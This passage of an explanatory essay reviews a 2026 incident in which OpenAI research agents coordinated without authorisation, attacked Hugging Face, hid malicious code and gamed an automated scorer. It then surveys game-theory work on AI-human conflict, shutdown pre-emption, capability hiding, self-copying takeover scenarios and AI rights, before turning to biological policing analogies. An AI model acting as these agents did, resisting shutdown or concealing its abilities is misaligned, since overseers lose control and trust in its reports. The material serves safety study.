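None of the agents reported the problem to a person. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases where an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents decided that reporting wasn't their job, while others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Some raised the problem on the message board instead, as if the board were the proper authority.

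Dissent therefore had little effect. When an agent left, the group lost only that agent's labour, and hundreds of others carried on. OpenAI says that some agents went further and took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data, which was closer to rebellion against the group. But the attack continued until most of the agents stopped running and Hugging Face locked out the rest.

### How much the investigators could see

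Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR and Redwood took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. The researchers estimate that their data covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. They didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

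OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The report's other accounts of that reasoning are paraphrases, some of them uncertain. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

A more serious problem is that people couldn't read so much material in the time available. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summary didn't make clear that an agent had used a misleading description to hide malicious code. Wijk and colleagues warn that such summaries may make the agents' motives look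 better, and their coordination more impressive, than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The counts of messages and participants are therefore more reliable than the explanations of why agents acted. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out part of what influenced its choice.

### A product of training, a tribe, or a security failure?

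OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to training. It trains its models to divide work among several agents using an official communication tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channels. Typically, one agent left a note for itself in a shared system, and another found it and realised that they could communicate. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

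OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some agents for cheating, and that its agents rarely gave up on a puzzle. The longer an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to join the message board. Agents adopted goals from each other without asking whether the sender had any right to set them.

This account fits the evidence well, particularly the concentration of activity around puzzles no model had solved. But OpenAI looked for these patterns after the incident, and a behaviour that increases during training may have several causes. No outside group has tested the explanation by training similar models with and without the suspected causes.

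OpenAI's technical report also calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of circumstances. The message board that agents built in May is evidence against this, because it began with ordinary training tasks that depended on missing files. Techdirt reports another case in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate.

The psychologist Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents behaved as a tribe rather than the swarm many reports described. Members of a swarm, such as birds in a flock, react to their neighbours without needing a leader or shared plan. A tribe has common norms, members who make sacrifices for the group, and institutions that outlast them. Morris sees all three on the message board and believes they make the agents more powerful than a swarm.

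The coordinators, the veto rules and the handover of notes support this view. The organisation also outlasted many of its members. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that, according to OpenAI's report, agents based on a different model later found the old messages and used them to finish one of the projects.

Some of Morris's other evidence is weaker. Morris compares the agents' tampering with records to the way human communities manage their reputations, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer into passing them. Morris also says the agents went through the same steps as human cultural evolution, only much faster. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of managers, mailboxes and digital signatures, so the agents may have copied these institutions rather than developed them. The agent that accepted GO from a stranger was following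 its neighbour, much as a member of a swarm would.

Other writers think this kind of language makes the incident sound stranger than it was. Rao describes a dispute between people who see an early machine civilisation and security experts who see an ordinary failure, with exposed login details and a badly isolated test. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Newport says the explanation for the "swarm" is relatively mundane. Poor security explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of agents with separate tasks divided up the work once they could communicate.

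Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that "rogue" treats software as if it were human and obscures important issues. Fortune (2026) adds that such language is convenient for AI companies because it shifts attention away from human responsibility. The blogger Goedecke replies that describing agents in human terms needn't excuse anyone, since OpenAI would still have been to blame if overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face.

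The word is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whose rules an agent has broken. The attackers broke OpenAI's rules but mostly followed the board's. The agents that refused to join stayed closer to what OpenAI wanted but were out of line by the group's standards.

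## Would AIs avoid conflict with human governments?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face never tried to bargain with the company. A government is a more dangerous opponent, because it can cut the power to a data centre, arrest the people who run an AI system or use its army. An AI system whose aims conflicted with a government's would therefore have a strong reason to settle, and so would the government if the AI could do serious damage.

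In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein argues that AIs and humans could still easily end up fighting. Goldstein considers AIs that reason strategically, have goals that conflict with people's and have roughly human-level power. Their level of power matters because people could switch off much weaker AIs, while much stronger ones would have about as little need to bargain with people as people have to bargain with ants.

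AIs wouldn't need their own state to go to war with a human government. Most wars today are civil wars, and AIs inside existing countries could fight one as loosely organised guerrillas. Goldstein describes how they might also build a state, starting with labour strikes at the companies that use them and moving on to pooled funds, police forces and taxes.

### Estimating who would win

Two sides may fail to reach a settlement if both are too confident of winning. In the earlier example, a gap of more than 20 percentage points between their estimates of the chance of winning was enough to prevent one. Goldstein thinks AIs and people are unusually likely to disagree by this much.

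The winner of a war between AIs and a government would be hard to predict. States judge each other's strength from military budgets, familiar weapons and past wars, but AIs and people have never fought a war. Developers measure an AI's abilities with benchmarks, often multiple-choice tests, and nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of victory. The fighting might be over computer networks instead of land, and germs and poison gas don't hurt software. An AI might also use a strategy it never showed in testing, and its designers can't read its plans from its weights.

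These difficulties affect both sides, and two sides that are equally unsure can still agree on the odds, so Goldstein needs a reason to expect their errors to differ. One is that AIs and people may analyse the same evidence differently. Another is that either side may bluff, which works better when the truth is hard to check. People may also be overconfident, because many don't believe that software could ever be a real opponent. In the example, a government that is certain of winning will end up fighting any AI that gives itself more than a 20% chance of winning.

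### Bargaining with a rising power

Better measurement wouldn't remove the commitment problem. Humanity would be in the same position as D, the declining side, which attacked because it correctly foresaw the terms it would have to accept later. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect power to shift toward AI systems. They improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, they sometimes gain an ability suddenly, and they may speed up their own development by doing AI research.

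States have fought to prevent shifts in power. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. To stop an AI from gaining power, a government might only need to order it shut down. But an AI that expected the order would have a reason to act first.

The issues most in dispute would also affect the balance of power, as the Finnish islands did in 1939. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, while being allowed to improve itself would strengthen it. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because allowing limited self-improvement also allows a limited shift in power. That seems too pessimistic, since on Powell's analysis a shift causes war only if it is large compared with what the two sides would save by not fighting. A small enough concession could therefore be safe.

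### Missing limits on escalation

Even if a war began, both sides would gain by limiting it. Goldstein illustrates this with a Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating is best only if the other side cooperates too.

| | Other side fights a limited war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **Total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Each side prefers a limited war if it expects the other to hold back, and a total war if it doesn't. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems with focal points, which are options that stand out enough that each side expects the other to choose them. If several players win a prize for picking the same number above zero without communicating, most pick 1. In war, a river, a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons can be a focal point.

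Many of these limits depend on the two sides being alike. An army may spare enemy civilians partly so that the enemy will spare its own, but AIs may have no civilians. They may also have no territory, and their data centres may be in cities, where attacking them could kill many people.

Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. Governments could also publish a "price list", an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard. For each human city, the list would name a group of computers that governments would destroy if AIs attacked that city. This would deter an AI that valued those computers, but not one that had already copied itself elsewhere.

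### Would legal rights make peace pay?

Under current law, an AI system is the property of its owner, who may delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this puts people and AIs with different goals into a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, people attack by shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and AIs attack by permanently disabling people's ability to interfere. Each cell gives the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second.

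| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. The numbers are arbitrary, but their order reflects the assumptions that a successful attacker can seize what the loser would have used, that fighting destroys resources, and that attacking is better than defending.

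Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has little left to lose. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted while still letting humans exploit them. If this gives AIs 1,500 and humans 3,500, AIs would rather obey than fight and get 1,000, and humans would rather exploit AIs than leave them alone and get 3,000. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement works, because AIs need more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation, which adds up to more than 3,999. Humans would also gain by later breaking their promise not to delete AIs.

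Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because the winner could destroy the courts, but ordinary contracts are small enough to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, which it could use for its own goals. In their model, each side gains 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades it has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

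The calculation ignores any preference for having things sooner. Salib and Goldstein say that including one would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but this is true only if the preference is slight. If each side values the next trade at more than 0.06% less than the current one, even an endless series of trades is worth less than 5,000. Billions of trades a year would make the discount on each one tiny, so trade could still keep the peace, but only if it is frequent and both sides expect it to last.

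Adding contracts turns the prisoner's dilemma into another Stag Hunt, where peace still requires trust because attacking remains the best response to an expected attack. The model also fixes an attacker's total payoff at 5,000, however long the two sides have traded. In reality, an AI could trade for ten years, keep its earnings and then attack a richer opponent.

There is some evidence that trade makes peace more likely among people. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In all of these cases, each side still needed things the other could provide.

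### Objections to the trading solution

A much stronger AI might not need to trade with humans. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if human labour becomes worthless to AIs, but think this could take a long time because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any typist still gains by hiring one, because the surgeon can spend the time saved on surgery. AIs might likewise leave some work to people even after AIs are better at everything. However, comparative advantage implies only that human work would have some value, which could be less than the value of the land and energy people use.

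An AI might also stop respecting the legal system that gave it rights. It could sue in human courts while it was weak and ignore them once it was strong. The right to own property would help it become stronger, since it could buy the computers it needed. *AI Rights for Human Safety* is explicitly about AIs of moderate power, for which an attack on humanity would be risky.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a contract that gives AIs an inalienable right to own their weights and the computing power they need. It argues that even a superintelligence would honor this contract, partly because the contract would protect AIs from each other. That gives AIs a reason to respect one another's rights, but they could do so without respecting humans' rights.

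*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes letting people restrict a dangerous AI, but only through a fair legal process. An AI that trusted the process would have less reason to strike first than one its owner could delete at any moment. The proposal depends on people paying for such a system and on AIs accepting limits on their freedom, so it again faces Goldstein's problem with off-switches.

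In all these models, humanity is one player, but an AI would face companies, courts and about 200 governments. A promise from one of them wouldn't bind the others, and their incentives differ. Salib and Goldstein note that a company that replaces a disobedient AI gets the benefit, while everybody shares the risk that the AI will retaliate. A company may therefore start a fight that humanity as a whole would rather avoid. An AI could also make governments compete for its services by offering them to whichever one gave it the most freedom.

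### When AIs no longer need people

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether peace would leave people better off than they were before AI. Mutualism is a relationship in which both sides do better than they would without each other. Bargaining may not lead to mutualism, because it guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. If a stronger side can take things by force, that may be less than the weaker side had before the two met.

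In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI is only a fraction *θ* as productive without people's help as with it. An AI that doesn't care about people will therefore give up at most 1 − *θ* of the resources to keep their help. If *θ* is 0.6, for example, the AI gains from any deal in which it gives up less than 40% of the resources.

Suppose people need 10% of the resources to live as well as they did before AI, and 5% is enough to keep them working. Both sides can benefit from a deal only if *θ* is below 0.9. If *θ* rises to 0.95, the AI will give people no more than 5%, leaving them worse off than before. In general, *θ* must be less than 1 minus the larger of the two shares. The AI's overall capability doesn't affect this limit, because greater capability increases what the AI can produce with and without people in the same proportion.

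Even an AI that depends completely on people may treat them badly. If it has nearly all the bargaining power, it will offer just enough to keep them working, or what they could get without a deal if that is more. In this example, 5% is enough to keep them working but leaves them worse off than before AI.

People also have leverage if they can damage the AI when talks fail. How much leverage depends on the size of the damage relative to what the AI can produce. An attack that destroys 20 units of output is a serious threat to an AI that produces 100 but a minor one to an AI that produces 10,000. An AI that neither needs people nor cares about them will leave them the share they need only if they can threaten damage greater than that share.

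If people lose both kinds of leverage, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. Let *α* be the weight the AI gives to human welfare, where 0 is indifference and 1 means it cares about nothing else. Let *κ* be the AI's capability, *x* the share people need and *b* their welfare before AI. Mohseni proves that, for a fully independent AI, *α* must be at least

*κx* / (*κx* + *b*).

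With *x* at 0.1 and *b* at about 0.63, the model's standard value, an AI with a capability of 10 needs an *α* of at least 0.61, and one with a capability of 1,000 needs at least 0.994. The numbers depend on the units, but the required *α* rises with capability because the model assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so a more capable AI finds ever more valuable uses for the resources people need. If its goals can be satisfied, moderate care may be enough.

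AIs that care about people also have to compete with AIs that don't. An AI that leaves people 10% of its resources grows more slowly than one that leaves them nothing. If overseers catch uncaring AIs half the time, they have to take at least 20% of a caught AI's resources to stop such AIs from spreading.

Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that more capable AIs will depend less on people and will be harder to hurt. The first assumption is more doubtful, because new kinds of work for people may keep appearing. Mohseni also treats each side as a single party in most results. In the results where several groups of people can supply the same thing, they fare worse, because they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Control over chips or data centres therefore protects the people who have it, and the rest of humanity has to rely on their goodwill.

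*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a related result with a simpler game. People choose whether to trust an AI or shut it down preemptively, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Peace can be an equilibrium if the AI expects to be worse off fighting people who trust it. Otherwise, the only equilibrium is conflict. Even when peace is possible, an AI that expects people to shut it down anyway may be no worse off resisting.

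### Lessons from nature, and from numbers

Optimists can point out that many unequal relationships in nature don't end in destruction. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops, avoid jellyfish because killing them all would be more trouble than swimming elsewhere, and ignore plankton. AIs might similarly find people useful, keep out of their way or take no interest in them. Greater ability makes it easier to destroy a rival, but also to avoid one or find something to trade.

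This is a good argument against treating extermination as the natural result of unequal power. It is less useful for judging how likely peace is, because most of the species that people ignore have nothing people want, whereas AIs and people would both use land and electricity. People were also indifferent to many rainforest species, but wiped them out once they wanted the land. Mohseni accepts that people would be safe if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs, but points out that an AI could harm them without violence by outbidding them for energy and materials.

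The pessimistic case doesn't require superintelligence. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. By one rough estimate, the computers that trained the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and run more copies. Until they had a refuge, perhaps on property rented by people they had paid or deceived, governments could raid or disconnect their data centres.

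If these copies acted together, it wouldn't matter much that different companies owned them. But the argument depends on them acting together, and AIs with different goals would face the same bargaining problems with each other as with people. The agents on the July message board organised quickly without being told to, but nearly all were instances of one model and they wanted the same thing. The incident is better evidence that copies of one model can cooperate than that all AIs would side with each other against humanity.

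### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a series of lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, which he puts at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover, he means that AIs pursuing their own goals would make the decisions that matter on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also gave a stark warning at the event.

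In an interview, Christiano also estimated a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the chance of an actual takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The two estimates may rest on different assumptions about whether development slows, but together they suggest that he expects some AIs capable of taking over not to do so, at least not immediately.

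Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises Christiano's scenario. In a much larger version of the July incident, a group of agents inside an AI company would take control of the company and copy themselves onto outside computers. Billions of copies would then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet and overthrow the US government.

These probabilities are one expert's judgement, not the output of a formal model. They reflect a disagreement about timing that affects all the arguments above. Goldstein's analysis and the proposal to give AIs rights apply to a period when AIs are strong enough to fight but weak enough to fear losing. Governments can develop courts, treaties and habits of trade if that period lasts for decades, but if AIs go from controllable to unstoppable within months, both sides may have a reason to bargain for hardly any time.

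### Losing influence without a war

AIs might avoid conflict with governments and still end up in charge. When tractors and cars replaced horses and mules in the United States, owners stopped needing the animals, and most of them disappeared without any conflict.

Mohseni describes an argument by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) that something similar could happen to people. States, economies and cultures serve human interests partly because they rely on human work and thought. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and on soldiers' obedience has to keep enough of them content. If AIs did most of the work and paid most of the taxes, a government could ignore its citizens.

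The government could then lose influence too, even if no AI disobeyed an order. Officials might approve plans they could no longer evaluate, because AI advice had usually proved better than their own judgment. Each decision to rely on AI might be sensible on its own.

Voters could still object, and laws that reserve certain decisions for people would slow the process. But a country that insisted on human decisions might fall behind one that didn't. Under the bargaining model, such a change would be a success because nobody fights. That is one reason to judge a peace by its terms as well as by the absence of war.

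### AIs that act for a rival state

An AI that attacks a government may be carrying out another government's orders. That would be a war between states, even if software did all the fighting. Mohseni writes that if AI remains a tool, the other party in the bargain is the people who control it. The attacking state would have cities, citizens and leaders to protect, so the usual deterrents and limits on war could still work. Making the AI more obedient wouldn't prevent such a war, because the attacking state wants an obedient AI.

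While an attack is happening, it can be hard to tell whether people are directing the AIs or the AIs are acting on their own. The hackers known as GTG-1002 directed Claude's espionage in 2025, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative. Even after that attack was over, OpenAI took a week to trace it to its own test. If agents had attacked a power grid during a diplomatic crisis, the victim might have spent that week blaming a rival state.

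The cases can also overlap. A government might run an AI that appears loyal but has its own aims, and might ignore warnings about it because giving it up would leave the country weaker than its rivals.

### Would slower development help?

Slower progress would ease the commitment problem if it made each shift in power smaller. Suppose that in the earlier example, D's chance of winning had fallen from 70% to 50% instead of to 20%. Its rival would then have had to concede 40 in the second period. If D also received the whole first prize of 100, it could have got 140 from peace. That is more than the 130 it expected from war, so it would have had no reason to attack.

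Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. A cap that only some developers observe could make things worse, since the balance of power between states might shift faster. In the interview with Patel, Christiano argues that AI companies should stop working on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence during its development, and the American companies couldn't slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

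People also have to know when to slow down. Mohseni shows that if they stop any AI they find to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its ability, provided it loses little by hiding it and is unlikely to be caught. Even an AI that cares about people has this reason if it values continuing its work. If people also considered how well an AI's aims matched their own, a caring AI would have less reason to hide its ability, but aims are harder to measure than ability.

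Slowing down doesn't stop power from eventually shifting. A government could accept slightly worse terms each year, never have a reason to fight, and end up with almost no power. To avoid this, people would need to bind AIs to future terms while people could still stop the next system from being built. If they waited, the AIs would have more say over the terms and might be able to outwit whoever had to enforce them.

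## How do bodies and insect colonies stop their parts from rebelling?

A collective at peace with all outsiders may still have a rogue member. Biologists have studied this problem for decades in animal bodies and in colonies of ants, bees and wasps. Their findings are the basis for comparing a rogue AI to a rogue cell. The trillions of cells in a human body work together for decades, but cancer causes about one death in six.

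### Why cells sacrifice themselves

A human body grows from a single fertilised egg, so its cells have almost the same genes. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out why this favours cooperation. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours a sacrifice when

*rB* > *C*.

Here *C* is the number of offspring the individual loses by making the sacrifice, and *B* is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely than chance the two are to share genes.

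For full siblings in most animals, *r* is 1/2, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. For two cells with identical genes, *r* is 1, so any benefit greater than the cost is enough. The cost to a skin cell is also very small, because its descendants die with the body. Its genes can reach the next generation only through eggs or sperm.

Mutation renews the conflict between a cell and the rest of the body. If a skin cell acquires a new mutation, the body's eggs and sperm don't carry it, so the body's survival doesn't help pass the mutation on to offspring. If the mutation makes the cell divide faster, the cell's descendants become more common, even if they eventually kill the body and themselves.

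*The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* (Capp, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes how bodies limit this evolution among their own cells by reducing both the number of mutations and the advantage that a mutant cell gets. *Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis, 2015) argues that every large cooperative system needs several overlapping checks, even if its members are genetically identical. The checks don't have to work forever, because evolution favours a body that controls its cells well enough, and for long enough, to reproduce.

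### How cancer cells cheat

Biologists often describe cancer as cheating. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) defines cheating as breaking shared rules in a way that helps the cheater survive or reproduce. The term doesn't imply that a cell has a strategy. The paper identifies five kinds of cooperation that a body depends on, and cancer cells can cheat on each of them.

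| Cooperation | What healthy cells do | What cancer cells do |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited division** | Divide only when the body needs new cells | Keep dividing |
| **Controlled death** | Die when they are damaged or no longer needed | Survive |
| **Division of labour** | Specialise in the work of their tissue | Lose their specialisation and form disorganised masses |
| **Sharing resources** | Share oxygen and nutrients | Take more than their share, often by causing new blood vessels to grow towards them |
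| **Maintaining the surroundings** | Clear waste and maintain the protein scaffold between cells | Break down the scaffold and invade other tissue |

Aktipis and colleagues looked for cancer and similar growths in animals, plants, fungi and algae. They found cells that had lost their specialisation in every form of multicellular life, although the standard list of cancer's hallmarks at the time did not include loss of specialisation. The evidence outside humans and mice is often thin. For example, a tumour reported in a sea cucumber may have been an unusual outgrowth of the gut.

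Whales and elephants have more cells that could mutate than smaller animals do, but they get less cancer than their size would suggest. Biologists call this Peto's paradox. The likely explanation is that large animals evolved stronger defences. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, an important tumour-suppressing gene, while people have one.

### Limits on division, cell death and tissue structure

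Most cells in an adult body rarely or never divide. The main exceptions are stem cells, their immediate descendants and the cells of a few tissues that regenerate well, such as the liver. A dividing cell has to pass a series of checkpoints. Tumour suppressor genes such as TP53 and RB1 can halt division if the cell's DNA is damaged or conditions are wrong.

If the damage is too serious to repair, the protein made by TP53 can trigger programmed cell death, in which the cell takes itself apart. Bodies also use programmed cell death for routine work, such as removing the tissue between an embryo's fingers. A mutation can disable this defence because the machinery is inside the cell it has to destroy. About half of human cancers have a mutation in TP53.

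Tissue structure limits the harm from faulty cells without needing their cooperation. In the skin, a small number of stem cells produce all the others, which specialise, die and flake off. According to Capp and colleagues, the outer layer of human skin may replace itself completely in 40 to 56 days. Most mutant skin cells therefore leave the body before they can do harm, and only a mutation in a long-lived stem cell is likely to last. Aktipis describes this arrangement as a way of suppressing evolution, because it leaves few lasting cell lineages for selection to act on.

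Thin sheets of protein called basement membranes also hold cells in place. *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution* (Salzet, 2026) compares these defences to the enforcement of a social contract and describes cancer as the result of their gradual erosion. Ageing, scarring and chronic inflammation can weaken tissue structure and leave places where abnormal cells can grow.

### How immune cells recognise a tumour

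The immune system can destroy abnormal cells that get past the other defences. Almost every cell in the body breaks down samples of the proteins it makes and displays the fragments on its surface, attached to molecules called MHC. Killer T cells check these fragments. Each T cell has a receptor that binds to only a small range of fragments, and different T cells have different receptors.

T cells mature in the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone. Most T cells that bind strongly to fragments of the body's normal proteins die there. The survivors mainly respond to unfamiliar fragments, which may come from a virus or from a protein altered by mutation. After other immune cells activate a T cell, it can kill any cell that displays its target.

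T cells therefore detect unusual proteins rather than harmful behaviour, so a cancer cell that divides too fast but makes only normal proteins may go unnoticed. A cell can also hide from T cells by displaying less MHC, but this exposes it to natural killer cells, which attack cells with too little.

Policing of this kind also changes the tumours that survive it. Robert Schreiber and colleagues developed this idea, called cancer immunoediting, from experiments on mice. It describes three phases:

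1. **Elimination.** Immune cells destroy abnormal cells before they form a noticeable tumour. *T‐Cell Immunity and Lung Cancer* cites an estimate that thousands of malignant cells arise in the body every day. Such estimates are hard to check, because successful elimination leaves no tumour to count.
2. **Equilibrium.** Some abnormal cells survive, but the immune system prevents them from spreading. This phase can last for years.
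3. **Escape.** Cells that the immune system can't recognise or attack multiply and form a growing tumour.

*Different evasion strategies in multiple myeloma* describes an experiment by Catherine Koebel that supports the existence of the equilibrium phase. Mice with healthy immune systems received low doses of a cancer-causing chemical and showed no growing tumours for a long time. When the researchers removed the animals' T cells and an immune signal called interferon gamma, tumours quickly appeared in half of them, growing from cancer cells that were already present.

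Tumours escape T cells through natural selection. Suppose a tumour has a million cells, and 1,000 of them don't display the fragment that the T cells recognise. If the T cells kill all the others, the tumour shrinks by 99.9%. But if it grows back from the survivors, the same T cells won't recognise it.

### Autoimmunity

An immune system that attacked anything slightly unusual would catch more tumours, but it would also destroy more healthy tissue. Immune systems already destroy healthy tissue in autoimmune diseases such as type 1 diabetes, in which T cells kill the cells in the pancreas that make insulin.

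These attacks can happen because the thymus doesn't remove every T cell that binds to normal fragments. The body has further safeguards. Regulatory T cells suppress other immune cells, and healthy cells can display a protein called PD-L1, which makes T cells less active.

Tumours exploit the same safeguards. According to *Human biomarker navigator*, they can escape immune attack by displaying more PD-L1 and attracting regulatory T cells. Some cancer drugs block PD-L1 or its receptor so that T cells can attack the tumour again. These drugs have saved many lives, but they can cause autoimmune inflammation of the gut, skin or other organs because healthy tissue relies on the same protection.

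### Why honeybees destroy each other's eggs

Insect colonies have a harder problem than bodies, because their members are not usually genetically identical. In a honeybee colony, the queen lays nearly all the eggs, and her daughters, the workers, do nearly all the work. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker has a relatedness of 0.5 to her own sons but only 0.25 to her brothers, the queen's sons, so she has a genetic incentive to lay eggs herself.

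Whether she should let other workers do the same depends on how many males the queen mated with. Any two workers have a relatedness of 0.25 through their mother. A male bee has only one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to each daughter, so having the same father adds another 0.5. If *n* males father equal numbers of workers, two workers have the same father with probability 1/*n*, and their average relatedness is 0.25 + 0.5/*n*. A worker passes half of her genes to her son, so another worker's relatedness to him is half of this, or

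0.125 + 0.25/*n*.

| Number of fathers | Own son | Another worker's son | Queen's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| **2** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **10** | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

If a colony's workers have more than two fathers, a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. She can then pass on more of her genes by destroying other workers' eggs so that the colony raises the queen's sons instead. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so the theory predicts that their workers will police each other.

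Ratnieks and Visscher (1989) tested this prediction in *Worker policing in the honeybee*. They took eggs laid by queens and workers from different hives, placed them side by side in a comb, and put the comb into another colony. In Ratnieks's lecture *Male Production*, photographs taken an hour later show that many of the workers' eggs have gone while the queens' eggs remain. All 15 colonies discriminated against workers' eggs. In normal colonies, only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

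Workers also make mistakes when policing. In earlier experiments, they destroyed about 98% of worker-laid eggs but also about half of the queen-laid ones. Kärcher and Ratnieks (2014), in *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs*, studied eggs that had not been moved with forceps and found a much lower error rate. Over two days, workers wrongly removed 9.6% of the queen's eggs from the cells for males and 4.1% from the cells for workers. The queen soon replaced most of these eggs, so the mistakes did the colony little harm.

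An error can be far more serious if policing continues after it has stopped serving a purpose. If a colony loses its queen and can't replace her, workers normally stop policing and raise a last batch of their own sons before the colony dies. *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony (Apis mellifera)* (Châline, Martin and Ratnieks, 2004) describes a colony that didn't stop. Its workers laid many eggs but destroyed them all, along with eggs brought from another hive. This resembles an autoimmune disease, in which the body's defences attack its own tissue.

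### Deterrence, and what kinship can't explain

Family ties alone don't explain why so few honeybee workers try to lay eggs. Ratnieks and Wenseleers (2008), in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many would do so in a large colony without policing. A worker that lays eggs may have sons of her own, but she stops working, which reduces the number of young the colony can raise. These effects balance when the share of workers laying eggs is

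(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*),

where *r* is the average relatedness between workers. With ten fathers, *r* is 0.3 and the share is 54%. With a single father, *r* is 0.75 and the share is still 14%.

About 40% of workers lay eggs in honeybee colonies without a queen, where workers normally stop policing each other (destroying eggs laid by other workers), compared with 0.01% to 0.1% in colonies with a queen. Ratnieks and Wenseleers conclude that most of this restraint is enforced. When almost every worker-laid egg is destroyed, laying brings almost no benefit, so over many generations natural selection favours workers that don't lay. Across ten species of bees and wasps, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective.

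Biologists disagree about why policing evolved. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, compared 50 species and found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that were workers' sons. They argue that policing may evolve because workers that compete to reproduce make the whole colony less productive. A later study of 109 species did find a link. Among the species with data on policing, workers policed each other in all 7 where they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only 7 of the other 34. Relatedness seems to matter, but it can't be the only cause.

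The tree wasp is one of the exceptions. Its queens usually mate only once, so workers should prefer each other's sons to the queen's. But *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris* (Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks, 2005) reports that in eight filmed colonies, 91% of the workers' eggs disappeared within a day, compared with 4% of the queen's. The queen destroyed about half of the missing workers' eggs, and workers destroyed the rest. Some workers that attacked an egg-layer had just laid an egg of their own, so part of this policing may have been competition between rivals.

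A queen can police a nest of about a hundred wasps, but not a hive of up to 50,000 bees. Workers can police large colonies because the number of police grows with the number of potential offenders.

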